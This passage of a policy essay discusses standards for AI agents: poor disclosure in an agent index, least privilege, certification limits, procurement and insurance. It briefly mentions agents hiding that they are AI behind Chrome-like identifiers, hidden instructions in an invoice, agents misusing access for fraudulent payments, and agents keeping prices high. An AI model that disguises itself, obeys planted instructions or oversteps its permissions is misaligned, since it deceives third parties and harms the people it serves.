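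Disclosure was also poor on matters that affect other firms' agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and six used identifiers that imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests so that recipients could verify where they came from. A supplier that wanted to treat agents differently from human customers would have struggled to tell them apart.

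A safeguard may exist even where a field is empty, because the researchers tested no agents and a company may keep its results private. The sample also excludes agents that companies build for their own use or for one specialised task, such as a manufacturer's own purchasing agent. Some companies have probably published more since the end of 2025. Still, a buyer that relied on public information could not have compared most of these products on safety.

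The business platforms also show how responsibility gets divided. On HubSpot's Breeze, customers build agents from templates, and HubSpot selects an OpenAI model automatically. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every use and that the customer can't inspect the model. The customer probably chose the agent's permissions, HubSpot designed its tools and OpenAI trained its model, so if the agent misuses its access, an assessor who examines only one of the three companies may find nothing wrong.

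### Late rules, paperwork and incumbents

Critics object that standards arrive after the technology has changed. NIST's overlays support this objection, since 14 months passed between the first proposal and the October update without a draft for agents. During that time, MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol, so a control for protecting sessions would already have been out of date.

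But this objection is much weaker for least privilege than for the details of a protocol. Computer scientists described the principle in the 1970s, and the test with 53 forbidden operations would work on any model and any protocol. Waiting can prevent a bad choice of protocol. When Staufer and colleagues collected their data, 20 of the 30 agents supported MCP and only six supported A2A. Making A2A compulsory then would have imposed a choice that most developers had not yet made. It seems best to standardise the limits on an agent's access early and the format of its messages later.

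The charge that standards reward paperwork has better evidence. In the Index, 25 of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. These standards mostly concern how a company manages information security. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. HubSpot, for example, lists several compliance certifications and says an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A buyer can see a genuine certificate of this kind and still not know how the agent responds to hidden instructions in an invoice.

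Even a certificate based on tests can go out of date. In September 2013, assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, attackers entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took some 40 million card numbers. An annual assessment describes a system only on the days when assessors examine it, but an agent's permissions can change every hour. The manufacturer could instead run the 53 forbidden operations automatically every night and send the results to the assessor. These tests would cost little after the first run, and a company could not pass them with a well-written policy.

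Standards can also favour incumbents. A large company can pay engineers to sit on committees for years, but a firm with 20 employees usually can't. Those who attend may write requirements that match what they already sell. NIST's initiative supports "industry-led" standards. Dependence on a few suppliers makes the disadvantage for small companies worse. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so if a standard requires details about how a model was trained, a small company that builds agents can supply them only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cooperates.

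A standard can also help small vendors. Without one, a cautious buyer chooses the vendor it has heard of. If a small vendor can show that its agent passed the same public test as a large competitor's, its lack of a famous name matters less. For this to work, the test must be free and any competent firm must be able to run it. The standard must also set requirements for what the agent can do, instead of for the size of the vendor's compliance department. The test of forbidden operations meets both conditions, but a requirement for a 200-page risk report would not.

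### Force without a statute

A voluntary standard can become close to compulsory if customers insist on it. The best-known example is the payment card industry's standard, which the card companies wrote and enforce through contracts. It applies least privilege by restricting access to card data to people and systems with a business need, and it includes procedures for testing each requirement. Large merchants generally undergo a formal assessment every year, while small ones can usually complete a questionnaire. If a merchant fails, the card companies can fine its bank, which can pass the fine on to the merchant or stop processing its payments.

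A large manufacturer could buy only from vendors whose agents pass an agreed test. Governments can do this on a much larger scale. If NIST finishes its overlays and federal agencies start to require them in contracts, a vendor that wants to sell to the government will have to comply, and may find it cheaper to build one product for all its customers than to maintain two. Setting requirements through purchasing is faster than legislation because a buyer can change its conditions with the next contract. It also leaves vendors free to refuse and sell elsewhere.

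Insurers can put a price on a control. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has a 4% chance each year of making a fraudulent payment, with an average loss of $200,000, so the expected loss is $8,000 a year. If strict limits on the agent's credentials cap the loss at $20,000, the expected loss falls to at most $800. An insurer could then reduce the yearly premium by up to $7,200, which would more than cover a $3,000 yearly assessment. Insurers have pressed companies to adopt controls before, when many began to refuse cyber cover to those without a second login factor.

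Nobody knows whether 4% is the right figure, because there are few public records of losses caused by agents. An insurer that can't estimate the risk will charge everyone a high premium or exclude agents from the policy. One software fault in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, which is hard to insure. Mandatory incident reporting would give insurers better data, so a modest legal duty might make the voluntary system work better.

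Procurement and insurance mainly protect those who pay for them. The manufacturer will insist on controls that prevent fraudulent payments from its own account, but it has less reason to pay for controls that protect a driver from losing work because of a wrong weight. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with whoever built the assistant. Suppliers whose agents keep prices high together do not want to buy a product that would stop them. For harms like these, a voluntary standard can set a requirement and a test for meeting it, but the law has to supply the consequences for failing.
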